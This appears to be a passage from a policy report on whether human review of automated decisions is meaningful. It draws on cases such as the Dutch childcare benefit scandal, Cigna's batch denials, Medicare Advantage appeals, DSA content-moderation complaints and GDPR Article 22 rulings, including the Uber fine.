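The Dutch tax authority kept its reviewers but didn't give them the information they needed. It used software to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and a civil servant checked the ones with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these civil servants received no information about why the software had given a file a high score.

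Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Reviewers didn't know this, so they couldn't ignore it or complain about it. They knew only that a file was suspicious, so they had to look for anything that might be wrong with it, and a family's childcare paperwork often has some fault, such as a missing signature. The authority often demanded the whole benefit back over small faults, which left many families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

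This was nominal review, because the reviewers had the authority to look at a file but lacked the information to judge whether the software had flagged it correctly. It isn't good evidence that oversight weakened over time, because there are no figures for the quality of the checks before and after the scoring began. Political pressure to be tough on benefit fraud also explains much of what happened, even without a tight budget.

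### Doctors who sign in batches

American health insurers often use software to pick out claims they might refuse, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's system checked whether each test or treatment was one Cigna would pay for given the patient's diagnosis, and sent the mismatches to its doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

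In 2022, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each review, or about 100 hours in total. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would have taken 100,000 hours. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and pointed out that patients had already had the treatment. But a doctor can't consider a medical record in 1.2 seconds. These figures show that review was nominal in 2022, but without an earlier average they don't show whether it had once been better.

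UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used the estimates to cut off payment against the advice of the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, which depend partly on policy documents that promised decisions by clinical staff and doctors. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations are true.

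Both companies sell Medicare Advantage or have sold it. These are private plans that cover older and disabled Americans at public expense, and nearly all of their members need the insurer's approval in advance for some kinds of care. The health research organisation KFF collects figures on these decisions:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7 per cent, or 4.1 million | 12 per cent |
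| Denials appealed | 11.5 per cent | No figure |
| Appeals that overturned the denial | 80.7 per cent, fully or partly | 67 per cent |
| What the figures cover | All Medicare Advantage insurers | Non-urgent requests to the six largest |

The 2024 column comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and the 2025 column from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The difference between the columns doesn't show that denials rose sharply in a year, because KFF covered different insurers and requests in each and averaged them differently. The longer series, which uses one method, has no clear trend. Insurers denied 7.4 per cent of requests in 2022, 6.4 per cent in 2023 and 7.7 per cent in 2024. None of these figures measures how many denials a doctor studied,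 or for how long.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has required much less advance approval. That began to change on 1 January 2026, when the government started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI and other technology to check requests for services that the government considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. A licensed clinician must make any final decision that a request doesn't qualify, but the companies earn a share of the money their denials save, so they have a reason to want clinicians to work quickly and agree to denials.

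The pilot's rule therefore includes human review and sets no limit on its cost, but the payment terms create cost pressure. A high denial rate alone wouldn't show that this pressure had weakened review. Traditional Medicare already denied 22.9 per cent of the requests it checked in fiscal 2024, probably in part because it checks only a few kinds of service that people often overuse. Rechecking a random sample of denials would provide better evidence.

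### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

The families suing UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90 per cent, because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Eldridge's supporters made the same kind of argument in his case, pointing out that 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government preferred a figure of 3.3 per cent, which measured reversals as a share of all denials but left out the mistakes that agencies corrected at the first stage of review. Including those corrections raised the figure to 12.2 per cent. Powell treated the figures as relevant but not decisive.

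People who appeal aren't a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a persistent doctor or enough at stake to make the paperwork worthwhile. For all denials together,

share that were wrong = (share appealed × share of those that were wrong) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong).

If every reversal in 2024 corrected a real mistake, about 9 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials (0.115 × 0.807) were both appealed and wrong. Nobody knows what share of the unappealed denials were wrong. If none were, the overall error rate was 9 per cent. If a fifth were, it was 27 per cent, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was 81 per cent.

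A reversal may not mean that the first decision was a mistake, either. The doctor's office might have left out a document and sent it with the appeal. In Eldridge's time, 30 to 40 per cent of appeals involved a fresh medical examination, so the second decision-maker often had evidence that the first did not. Who hears the appeal also matters. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested, according to KFF, that this makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, have no such automatic step and overturned 47 per cent of appealed denials in 2025.

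Many unappealed denials may also be wrong. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and insurers still overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials every year. If only people with good cases had appealed at first, the additional appeals should have been weaker and failed more often. The mix of denials may have changed, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

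Michigan reviewed the cases of people who hadn't appealed, which nobody has done for Medicare Advantage. Across its two groups, it reversed about 70 per cent of 62,784 unappealed findings. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total, so an official who assumed that every unappealed finding was correct would have thought the system was at least 93 per cent accurate. People may not have appealed because they didn't receive the notice, didn't understand it or didn't believe they could win, reasons that have little to do with whether they committed fraud.

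### Cuts without a cost limit

| Case | Cost limit in the rule | Evidence that cost drove the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Eldridge | Yes, in the Supreme Court's test | The Court weighed cost, but it declined to add a hearing and removed nothing |
| Robodebt | None in the commission's account | Strong, since the savings forecast depended on removing staff |
| MiDAS | None in the fraud procedure, as far as the accounts show | Strong, since the agency planned to cut a third of its workers |
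| Dutch childcare benefit | None in the published accounts | Weak |
| Cigna | None in the states' duty, as ProPublica described it | Fairly strong, since batches saved nearly all of the doctors' time |
| UnitedHealth | None in the promise that the families rely on | Alleged |

The two clearest cuts to human review, in Australia and Michigan, came from unwritten pressure to reduce costs, so review can collapse even without a written cost limit. These cases don't rule out harm from a written limit, which might have made the cuts happen sooner or made them harder to challenge in court.

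A written cost limit might have made the cuts to human review harder to defend. Michigan already had one, because the test from Eldridge's case applies to state unemployment benefits. The agency's statements don't use the test to justify MiDAS, and it would have been a poor justification. The test weighs the claimant's interest and the risk of error against the government's interest, including cost. The 400 per cent penalty and very high error rate weigh heavily in the claimant's favour, and having a person read the file before accusing someone costs much less than the hearing Eldridge wanted. But the state measured that error rate only after the agency had stopped making automated findings.

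### What came back

Michigan's fully automated fraud accusations lasted less than two years. The agency stopped them in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government and shortly before a lawsuit. It then required trained staff to make every finding of fraud. The agency committed to the new practices in a settlement and agreed to keep delaying collection while someone appeals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a new state law that bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification. Federal guidance now stops states from letting automated systems decide cases on their own.

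The return of trained staff doesn't prove that the reviews became meaningful. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of all the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure can't be compared directly with the 44 per cent, because it covers more than fraud, includes only people who appealed, and probably includes some older decisions.

In Australia, the website worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries. In 2018 it turned to labour-hire companies because the government didn't want to employ more public servants. These workers could help people who phoned, but the averaging continued until two court cases ended it. In November 2019, more than three years after the full launch, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. The government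 later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. For automated decisions, the commission wanted a clear way for affected people to seek review, published explanations and business rules, and possibly a new body to audit the systems. It didn't recommend that a person approve every automated decision. More staff returned, and AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* quotes a minister as saying the government had created "literally thousands of ongoing public servant positions", though he didn't say how many would review debts.

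These reversals are evidence against a one-way decline in oversight, at least where the errors become a public scandal. Lawsuits brought about much of the change in both countries, as regulators and courts did with the credit bureaus. Wrong decisions that cost each person less, or that people can't recognise as wrong, may never lead to a lawsuit. The Dutch and Michigan refunds also repaid past losses rather than paying for better review in future.

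Michigan now uses AI to help review food-aid cases, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), which compares the project with MiDAS. The human verification law that followed MiDAS covers the unemployment agency, but a different department runs food aid.

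## What does content moderation show about review at very large volume?

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million moderation decisions that the EU's eight largest social media platforms reported for the second half of 2025. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for advance approval in all of 2024.

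No company could have people study that many decisions, so each has to choose where to use its moderators. EU law restricts that choice. The platforms it covers may not use software alone to decide a user's complaint about a decision, and the rule contains no cost limit.

### From flag to appeal

Meta removes less than 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people post on Facebook and Instagram in three months, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Reviewing 100 billion posts for ten seconds each would take about 550,000 people working full time for those three months. Meta's whole safety and security team has around 40,000 people.

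Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company moderates posts. Software compares each post with material that Meta has already banned, and AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. The software may then remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or send it to a moderator. Users' reports also add posts to the moderators' queue. Software prioritizes the queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. This is a sensible use of moderators' limited time because review is most valuable where a mistake would do the most harm.

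A user who loses a post can ask for another review. In the EU, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the first half of 2025. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,000 posts. The results differ greatly by type of violation:

| Reason for removal | Share removed by software | Restorations as a share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
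| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
| All removals | 81% | 35% |

Meta relies mostly on human moderators to judge threats and bullying, presumably because those judgements depend on context. Complaints about these removals succeed much less often than complaints about removals for nudity or cybersecurity. Moderators may make fewer mistakes than software. But the rules on bullying are also vaguer than those on nudity, so a second moderator may find the first one's decision easier to defend.

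### When the moderators went home

In early 2020 the pandemic sent moderators home, and platforms lost much of their human review for a reason unrelated to its cost. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let software remove more videos, knowing that some would not break its rules. It could have removed only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Its reviewers normally clear millions of wrongly flagged videos every quarter.

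Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter to 325,000 in the second, and reinstated videos rose from 41,000 to 161,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore doubled, from 25 to 50 per cent.

Creators who appeal aren't typical of all those whose content is removed, but that matters less than usual here because removals and appeals both roughly doubled. The share of creators who appealed therefore stayed about the same, at a little under 3 per cent. The most likely explanation is that wrong removals became much more common.

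YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the warnings that count against a channel, for most videos that no person had reviewed. With less to lose, creators might have appealed only when they were sure of winning, which would by itself raise the reversal rate. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the extra errors therefore came from that choice, not only from the lack of reviewers. A company that loses its reviewers can also respond by enforcing its rules less.

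Facebook and Instagram cut back human review of appeals during the pandemic. Human moderators normally handled appeals, but users received notices that the company might not consider theirs. The digital rights group EFF found no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter of 2020 and very few on Facebook.

Closing appeals also removes evidence of error. Meta now publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals it later reverses, as a rough indicator of accuracy. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. If Meta had relied on that measure in 2020, its software would have looked much more accurate because hardly anyone could appeal.

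By September 2020, YouTube planned to increase the share of human review again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which cites the *Financial Times*. YouTube had already said that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they mattered most. The episode shows that a company may restore human review after a sudden loss, but it is unclear how far review recovered at YouTube, because there seems to be no public data series on the share of removals that a person checked.

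### A ban without a cost limit

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 20 lets people complain to a platform for free if it restricts their post or account, or if it rejects their report about somebody else's. Platforms must decide these complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified employees and not "solely" by automated means, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

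Neither requirement mentions expense, volume or feasibility, so a platform with fifteen million complaints has the same duty to each person who complains as a platform with fifteen. Cost does affect who has the duty, since the law exempts micro and small enterprises, as the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) confirms. The duty starts only when someone complains, and software may make the first decision alone.

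The wording doesn't settle what staff must do. "Supervision" might mean that a qualified employee oversees a system that handles thousands of complaints. The ban on solely automated decisions suggests that a person must contribute to each decision, but it doesn't specify how much, and the word "solely" has caused similar trouble in data protection law. The act also doesn't set a minimum number of moderators. When a member of the European Parliament asked about changes at TikTok, Virkkunen (2025) replied that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*). It does require platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, and the largest platforms must dedicate enough resources to doing so.

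Article 23 gives platforms one lawful way to reduce the number of complaints. After a warning, they may temporarily stop handling complaints from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found 1.65 million such suspensions in the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them on YouTube. Facebook had reported none for the first half of 2025. YouTube may receive more unfounded complaints, but as with the credit bureaus' filters, outsiders can't tell how many genuine complaints it also turns away.

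### Seventeen million reversals

Very large platforms disclosed the outcome of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and wholly or partly reversed their decision in 17.7 million (39 per cent). TikTok reversed 46 per cent and YouTube just under 10 per cent. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose the results. Over the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed 30 per cent of 165 million appealed decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

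Complaining clearly has an effect, since a company that automatically confirmed its first decisions would not restore millions of posts. But the totals don't separate complaints that a person decided from those where software reran the check and a person had little influence on the result. A high reversal rate could come from careful reviewers or from a second piece of software that corrects the first.

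The reversals also cast some doubt on the platforms' own accuracy figures. Social Media Today reported TikTok's statement that 97.6 per cent of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", which implies an error rate of 2.4 per cent. In the same period, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms. Reversals alone would be 2.8 per cent of those actions, which is already above the implied error rate without counting mistakes that nobody appealed. This doesn't prove that the accuracy figure is wrong, because the figures may cover different kinds of decision and some complaints concern posts that TikTok left up. It does suggest that somebody should check how TikTok confirms a decision as correct.

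### Winning because nobody answered

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. Users generally pay nothing or a small fee, and the platform pays most of the cost. The body's decision isn't binding, though platforms must engage with it in good faith. These bodies are useful evidence because their reviewers don't work for the company whose decisions they check.

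Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of 2025, but many of those losses involved no review of the post.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) makes it possible to separate the two. The Dublin-based body asks the platform for the disputed content, and if nothing arrives within 30 days it may decide for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made the following decisions:

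| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

Users won 88 per cent of all these cases but only 59 per cent of those in which someone saw the content. A default means that the platform didn't provide the content. It may have lost track of the post, disputed the body's authority or thought the case wasn't worth the trouble, and none of these reasons has anything to do with whether the post broke the rules.

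The difference can be large for account suspensions. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, but got the content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned only 35 per cent of those suspensions. This figure may not be representative, since a platform might be quicker to send the content when it expects to win.

The defaults do show a different problem, because platforms sometimes told the Appeals Centre that they couldn't find the post that had led to a ban. The company's own reviewer may not have seen the post either when the user first complained, although the company might have deleted it since then.

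Another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that, where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it decided 66 per cent of cases on the basis that information was missing, nearly always for the user. Where it carried out a substantive legal review, it still disagreed with the platform 72 per cent of the time. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are useful.

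Reviewed cases are better evidence, but people choose which disputes to bring. Advocacy groups that know the rules well sent the Appeals Centre many reports of hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre also overturned 52 per cent of nearly 600 decisions to remove posts. Most of the users who appealed those removals had presumably already lost an internal complaint, so platforms' reviewers probably miss a fair number of errors, but the figure isn't an error rate for all complaints.

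Users who win a dispute can't be sure that the platform will follow the decision. By User Rights' measure, TikTok handled content in line with that dispute body's view in nearly 90 per cent of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in around 13 per cent. Meta reported that Facebook implemented 32 per cent of decisions from all such bodies in the first half of 2025.

### Fewer moderators

TikTok's reported number of EU moderators fell 41 per cent, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026). The latest number is 64 higher than the previous one. Software made 94.1 per cent of TikTok's removals in that half-year without human review. Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report. Social Media Today suggested that this drop could be part of Meta's plan to replace moderators with AI.

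Replacing human moderators with software saves wages, but it can also be defended on grounds of quality, speed and moderators' welfare. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) puts the accuracy of the company's moderation systems at 99.2 per cent and cites gains in precision and consistency. Of the roughly 11 million videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter of 2020, over 70 per cent had fewer than ten views, which its product chief, Neal Mohan, presented as a demonstration of what AI can do. Human reviewers could hardly match that speed. Meta acknowledges that moderators sometimes have to look at graphic material, and its contractors provide psychological support. If software can recognise a known video of a killing, there is little reason to make another person watch it.

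Critics mostly object that software handles context badly. In 2020 Claire Wardle of First Draft, a non-profit that studied misinformation, said that AI had become good at finding violent or pornographic images but would struggle with a rambling three-hour conspiracy video. She added that people might also find such a video hard to judge. AI has improved a great deal since, so her example may be out of date.

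Smaller languages are a more current concern. The Slovak group digiQ sent the Appeals Centre posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others. Automated filters had missed these posts or platforms had not assessed them. The Appeals Centre overturned the platform in 84 per cent of the cases it could review. Meta's overturn rate for Slovak, 9.8 per cent, does not measure this kind of failure because it counts only posts that software wrongly removed.

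The overturn rate ranged from 5.9 per cent for Slovenian to 23.1 per cent for Italian and 24.7 per cent for Maltese. A shortage of reviewers does not seem to explain the differences, since Meta listed one reviewer for Maltese and 343 for Italian, but none for Irish, where the rate was 6.3 per cent. Differences in what people post and how readily they complain could matter as much as staffing.

Consistency can also be a drawback. A model that misclassifies a slang word may remove every post that contains it, whereas a moderator who misinterprets the word affects only the posts in one queue. Human review of complaints is one way to discover such a fault, so a company that automates the first decision has more reason to keep people reviewing complaints.

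### How much human judgement does a complaint get?

TikTok has enough moderators for a person to look at every complaint, at least briefly. It handled 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 257,000 hours, or the work of roughly 260 full-time people over six months, about 7 per cent of its EU moderators. At twenty minutes each, it would take more than 5,100 people, which is more than TikTok has for the EU. The number of complaints therefore puts strong pressure on a platform to keep each review very short, but doesn't force it to break the rule in Article 20. Article 20 has no cost limit, so any such pressure comes from outside its text.

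A minute is enough to review some posts, such as a removed photograph that clearly shows a sculpture rather than a naked person. A joke between friends that resembles a threat, or a quotation in a dialect, takes longer and may require an explanation from the person who posted it. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the European Commission's preliminary finding in October 2025 that Meta's appeals didn't let users explain their side or provide supporting evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, even a qualified reviewer with enough time would lack the information needed to decide some complaints, and those reviews would be nominal.

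In the first half of 2025, Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to resolve complaints on Facebook and Instagram. It took a median of 9.2 hours to act on Facebook users' notices of illegal content. Meta states that people review all of those notices except duplicates, but it makes no such statement about complaints. The gap is consistent with software settling most complaints and people handling the rest, though complaints may also be simpler, or Meta may put them first in the queue.

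In 35.8 per cent of the cases User Rights completed, the platform corrected its decision soon after User Rights passed on the user's explanation. The first human review may have been poor, or there may have been none. It is equally possible that the explanation contained something new, or that conceding was cheaper for the platform than contesting the case.

Complaints change millions of outcomes, so the right to complain has practical value whoever or whatever makes the decision. The ban has probably led to adequate human review of many obvious mistakes and nominal review of a good share of the cases that need context. Neither group can be counted, because the public figures don't show how many complaints a person decided, how long that person spent, or how many planted errors reviewers would catch. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether review of complaints has weakened as moderator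 numbers have fallen. The reversal rate hasn't visibly dropped, but worse software would push it up even while reviewers were missing more mistakes.

Better reporting may not settle this, because platforms don't describe their first decisions consistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. X marked practically all of its decisions there as involving no automation, which the researchers considered implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

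An auditor with access to the companies' logs could check a random sample of complaints and see who opened each file and for how long. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. However, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the platforms supplied some of the benchmarks for the first round of audits.

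## Has GDPR Article 22 kept humans in automated decisions?

The DSA's ban on deciding complaints "solely" by automated means takes the word "solely" from data protection law. An EU directive of 1995 gave people some protection from fully automated decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced that protection in May 2018. Article 22 covers lenders, employers, insurers and most public bodies. It contains no express cost limit, so a written limit can't explain any weakening of review under it.

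### From refusal to human intervention

Suppose a German bank's software refuses a loan. Article 22 raises four questions, in this order:

1. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects on the applicant? The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
2. Did a person take a meaningful part in the decision? If so, the ban doesn't apply.
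3. If nobody did, does the bank have an exception? It may automate the decision if that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented.
4. What does the bank owe the applicant afterwards? If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

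A bank that doesn't qualify for an exception under Article 22 breaks the law as soon as its software rejects an applicant, even if the bank offers a careful review the next day. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Other parts of the GDPR mention cost. Article 25, on designing systems to protect personal data, requires companies to take into account "the cost of implementation". Article 22 has no such phrase. The nearest equivalent is in Article 12, which lets a company charge for or refuse requests, including requests for human intervention, if it can prove they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. A bank could charge or refuse someone who demanded the same review every week, but not a first-time applicant just because their file would take all afternoon to review.

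### How to save money under Article 22

The cheapest way around the ban is to use a token human, who approves each decision without studying it. For the earlier lender with 30,000 refusals a year, an employee who spent ten seconds approving each one would need 83 hours, compared with 500 for lawful automation with review on request and 10,000 for studying every refusal. If nobody challenges the arrangement, the lender also avoids having to justify an exception.

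Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities completed in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, but the guidelines don't set a minimum time for the review.

A company can also argue that automation is necessary for a contract. On a strict reading it almost never is, because people can make the same decisions, as bank staff did with loans before computers existed. The guidelines are fairly strict and don't count automation as necessary if a less intrusive method would also be effective. But they allow for cases where there is too much data for routine human involvement to be practical. In their example, an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist.

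This lets employers rely on cost indirectly. Reading 20,000 applications for five minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours, about one person's working year. That is a lot of work for a single vacancy, but it is possible, so an employer who calls it impractical is objecting to the expense.

The third way to save money is to break the rule and wait to see whether a penalty follows. How well this works depends on how likely a penalty is, how large it is and how long it takes to arrive.

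### What the courts added

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that a credit score counted as a "decision" because a poor one led the lender to refuse the loan in almost every case. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this argument partly because it might have left the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

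The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. A regulator can therefore act without waiting for people to object.

However, the ruling may not give applicants a very useful reviewer. A credit agency employee can correct a record or recalculate a score, but can't grant a loan or ask about a new job. Lenders also have a new reason to show on paper that they don't rely strongly on the score, and a regulator would have to compare scores with outcomes to check this.

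An operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know why. In February 2025 (case C-203/22) the Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, but not just to hand over a complicated formula. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

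The court tied this explanation to the rights in Article 22, since people can't usefully contest a decision they don't understand. Better explanations could also make review on request more productive. Someone who learns that an old debt lowered her score can send proof that she paid it, which gives the reviewer something to check. The contract was for only €10 a month, and under a cost test like Hand's, a company could argue that refusing a contract that small never justifies twenty minutes of anyone's time. Article 22 applies if the decision significantly affects the person, whatever the review costs.

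In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed token human review in several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber said its staff had reviewed these cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court treated the company's use of fraud scores and driver profiles to allocate work as automated decision-making, and required Ola to disclose more.

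The Uber ruling is probably the most important of these for human review, because the company had to prove what its reviewers contributed. A company can't easily do that if it recorded only that someone clicked a button. Courts in other member states don't have to follow the ruling, though, because it is a national one.

The courts have widened the duty. It now covers companies that only supply a score and requires explanations that people can use, and at least one appeal court won't take a company's word that humans were involved. No court has decided how many minutes a review must last or how many errors a reviewer must catch, so a company can still meet the legal test with fairly poor reviews if it documents them well.

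### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €824,990,000 fine against Uber. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it would be the second-largest GDPR penalty, after Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from the French data protection authority, describes "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while suspended.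 The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed the complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers and added to it in 2021. It complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to two other fines, €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

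Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it didn't permanently close those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That works out to about €6.5 million a driver, but the count covers only one of the five years and excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily, though the ban covers them too.

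Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has made a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Reuters noted that courts often reduce or overturn headline fines after years of appeals.

The Dutch authority found that no human took part, which is the easiest kind of violation to establish, so the case was not quite a victory over nominal review, despite the large fine. The Amsterdam appeal raised the harder question of whether a person who did take part contributed anything, but it led to no comparable penalty. A company that compared the two outcomes might conclude that it should add a reviewer, even if that person contributes little.

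### What an eight-year delay does

| Starting point | Time until the fine |
|---|---|
| First of the incidents, 2018 | About eight years |
| French complaint, 2020 | About six years |
| Dutch investigation opens, April 2021 | Five years and four months |
| Last of the incidents, 2022 | About four years |

The law firm Taylor Wessing gave the date for the investigation when writing about the data transfers in the same complaint. The appeal will add to every figure in the table.

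A company deciding whether to pay for review can compare its cost with the expected penalty:

expected penalty today = chance of a fine × size of the fine ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years of delay.

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, €825 million in six years' time is worth about €520 million today, and in eight years' time about €446 million. The delay removes between a third and a half of the deterrent, but the remainder is still far more than the cost of reviewers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company suspends 100,000 accounts a year and pays someone €30 an hour to spend twenty minutes on each. The reviews would cost €1 million a year, or €5 million over five years. They would be worth paying for if the chance of such a fine exceeded about 1 per cent.

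Nobody in 2018 had reason to expect such a fine, because the GDPR had only just begun to apply. A company that expected a fine of €10 million, the amount of the first fine from the French complaint, would have valued it at €6.3 million after a six-year delay. It would have paid for review only if it thought the chance of a fine was at least about 80 per cent. Delay does more harm than the discounting suggests, because other companies have to guess the size of the penalty until one is imposed. They can now base their estimates on a very large fine, unless the courts reduce it.

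The way the fine was calculated offsets some of the effect of the delay. According to Sterling, the Dutch authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not its turnover in the years when the software was suspending drivers. If a company's turnover grows by 8 per cent a year and it discounts future payments at the same rate, delay does not reduce the present value of such a fine. Delay could still help a company whose turnover is declining.

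Managers don't always think like this. The person who saved €1 million on reviewers in 2019 may have received a bonus and changed jobs well before 2026. The fine also doesn't compensate the drivers for lost income. The Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action. Such claims could bring the company's costs closer to the losses it caused, but they will come even later than the fine.

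### Has practice followed?

There is some evidence that Article 22 has kept humans in automated decisions. Uber stopped the automated deactivations that the Dutch authority objected to. The incidents in the case end in 2022, about a year after the investigation opened and four years before the fine. If Uber changed its practice then, the investigation probably influenced it more than the fine did, though the company may also have been responding to the drivers' lawsuits.

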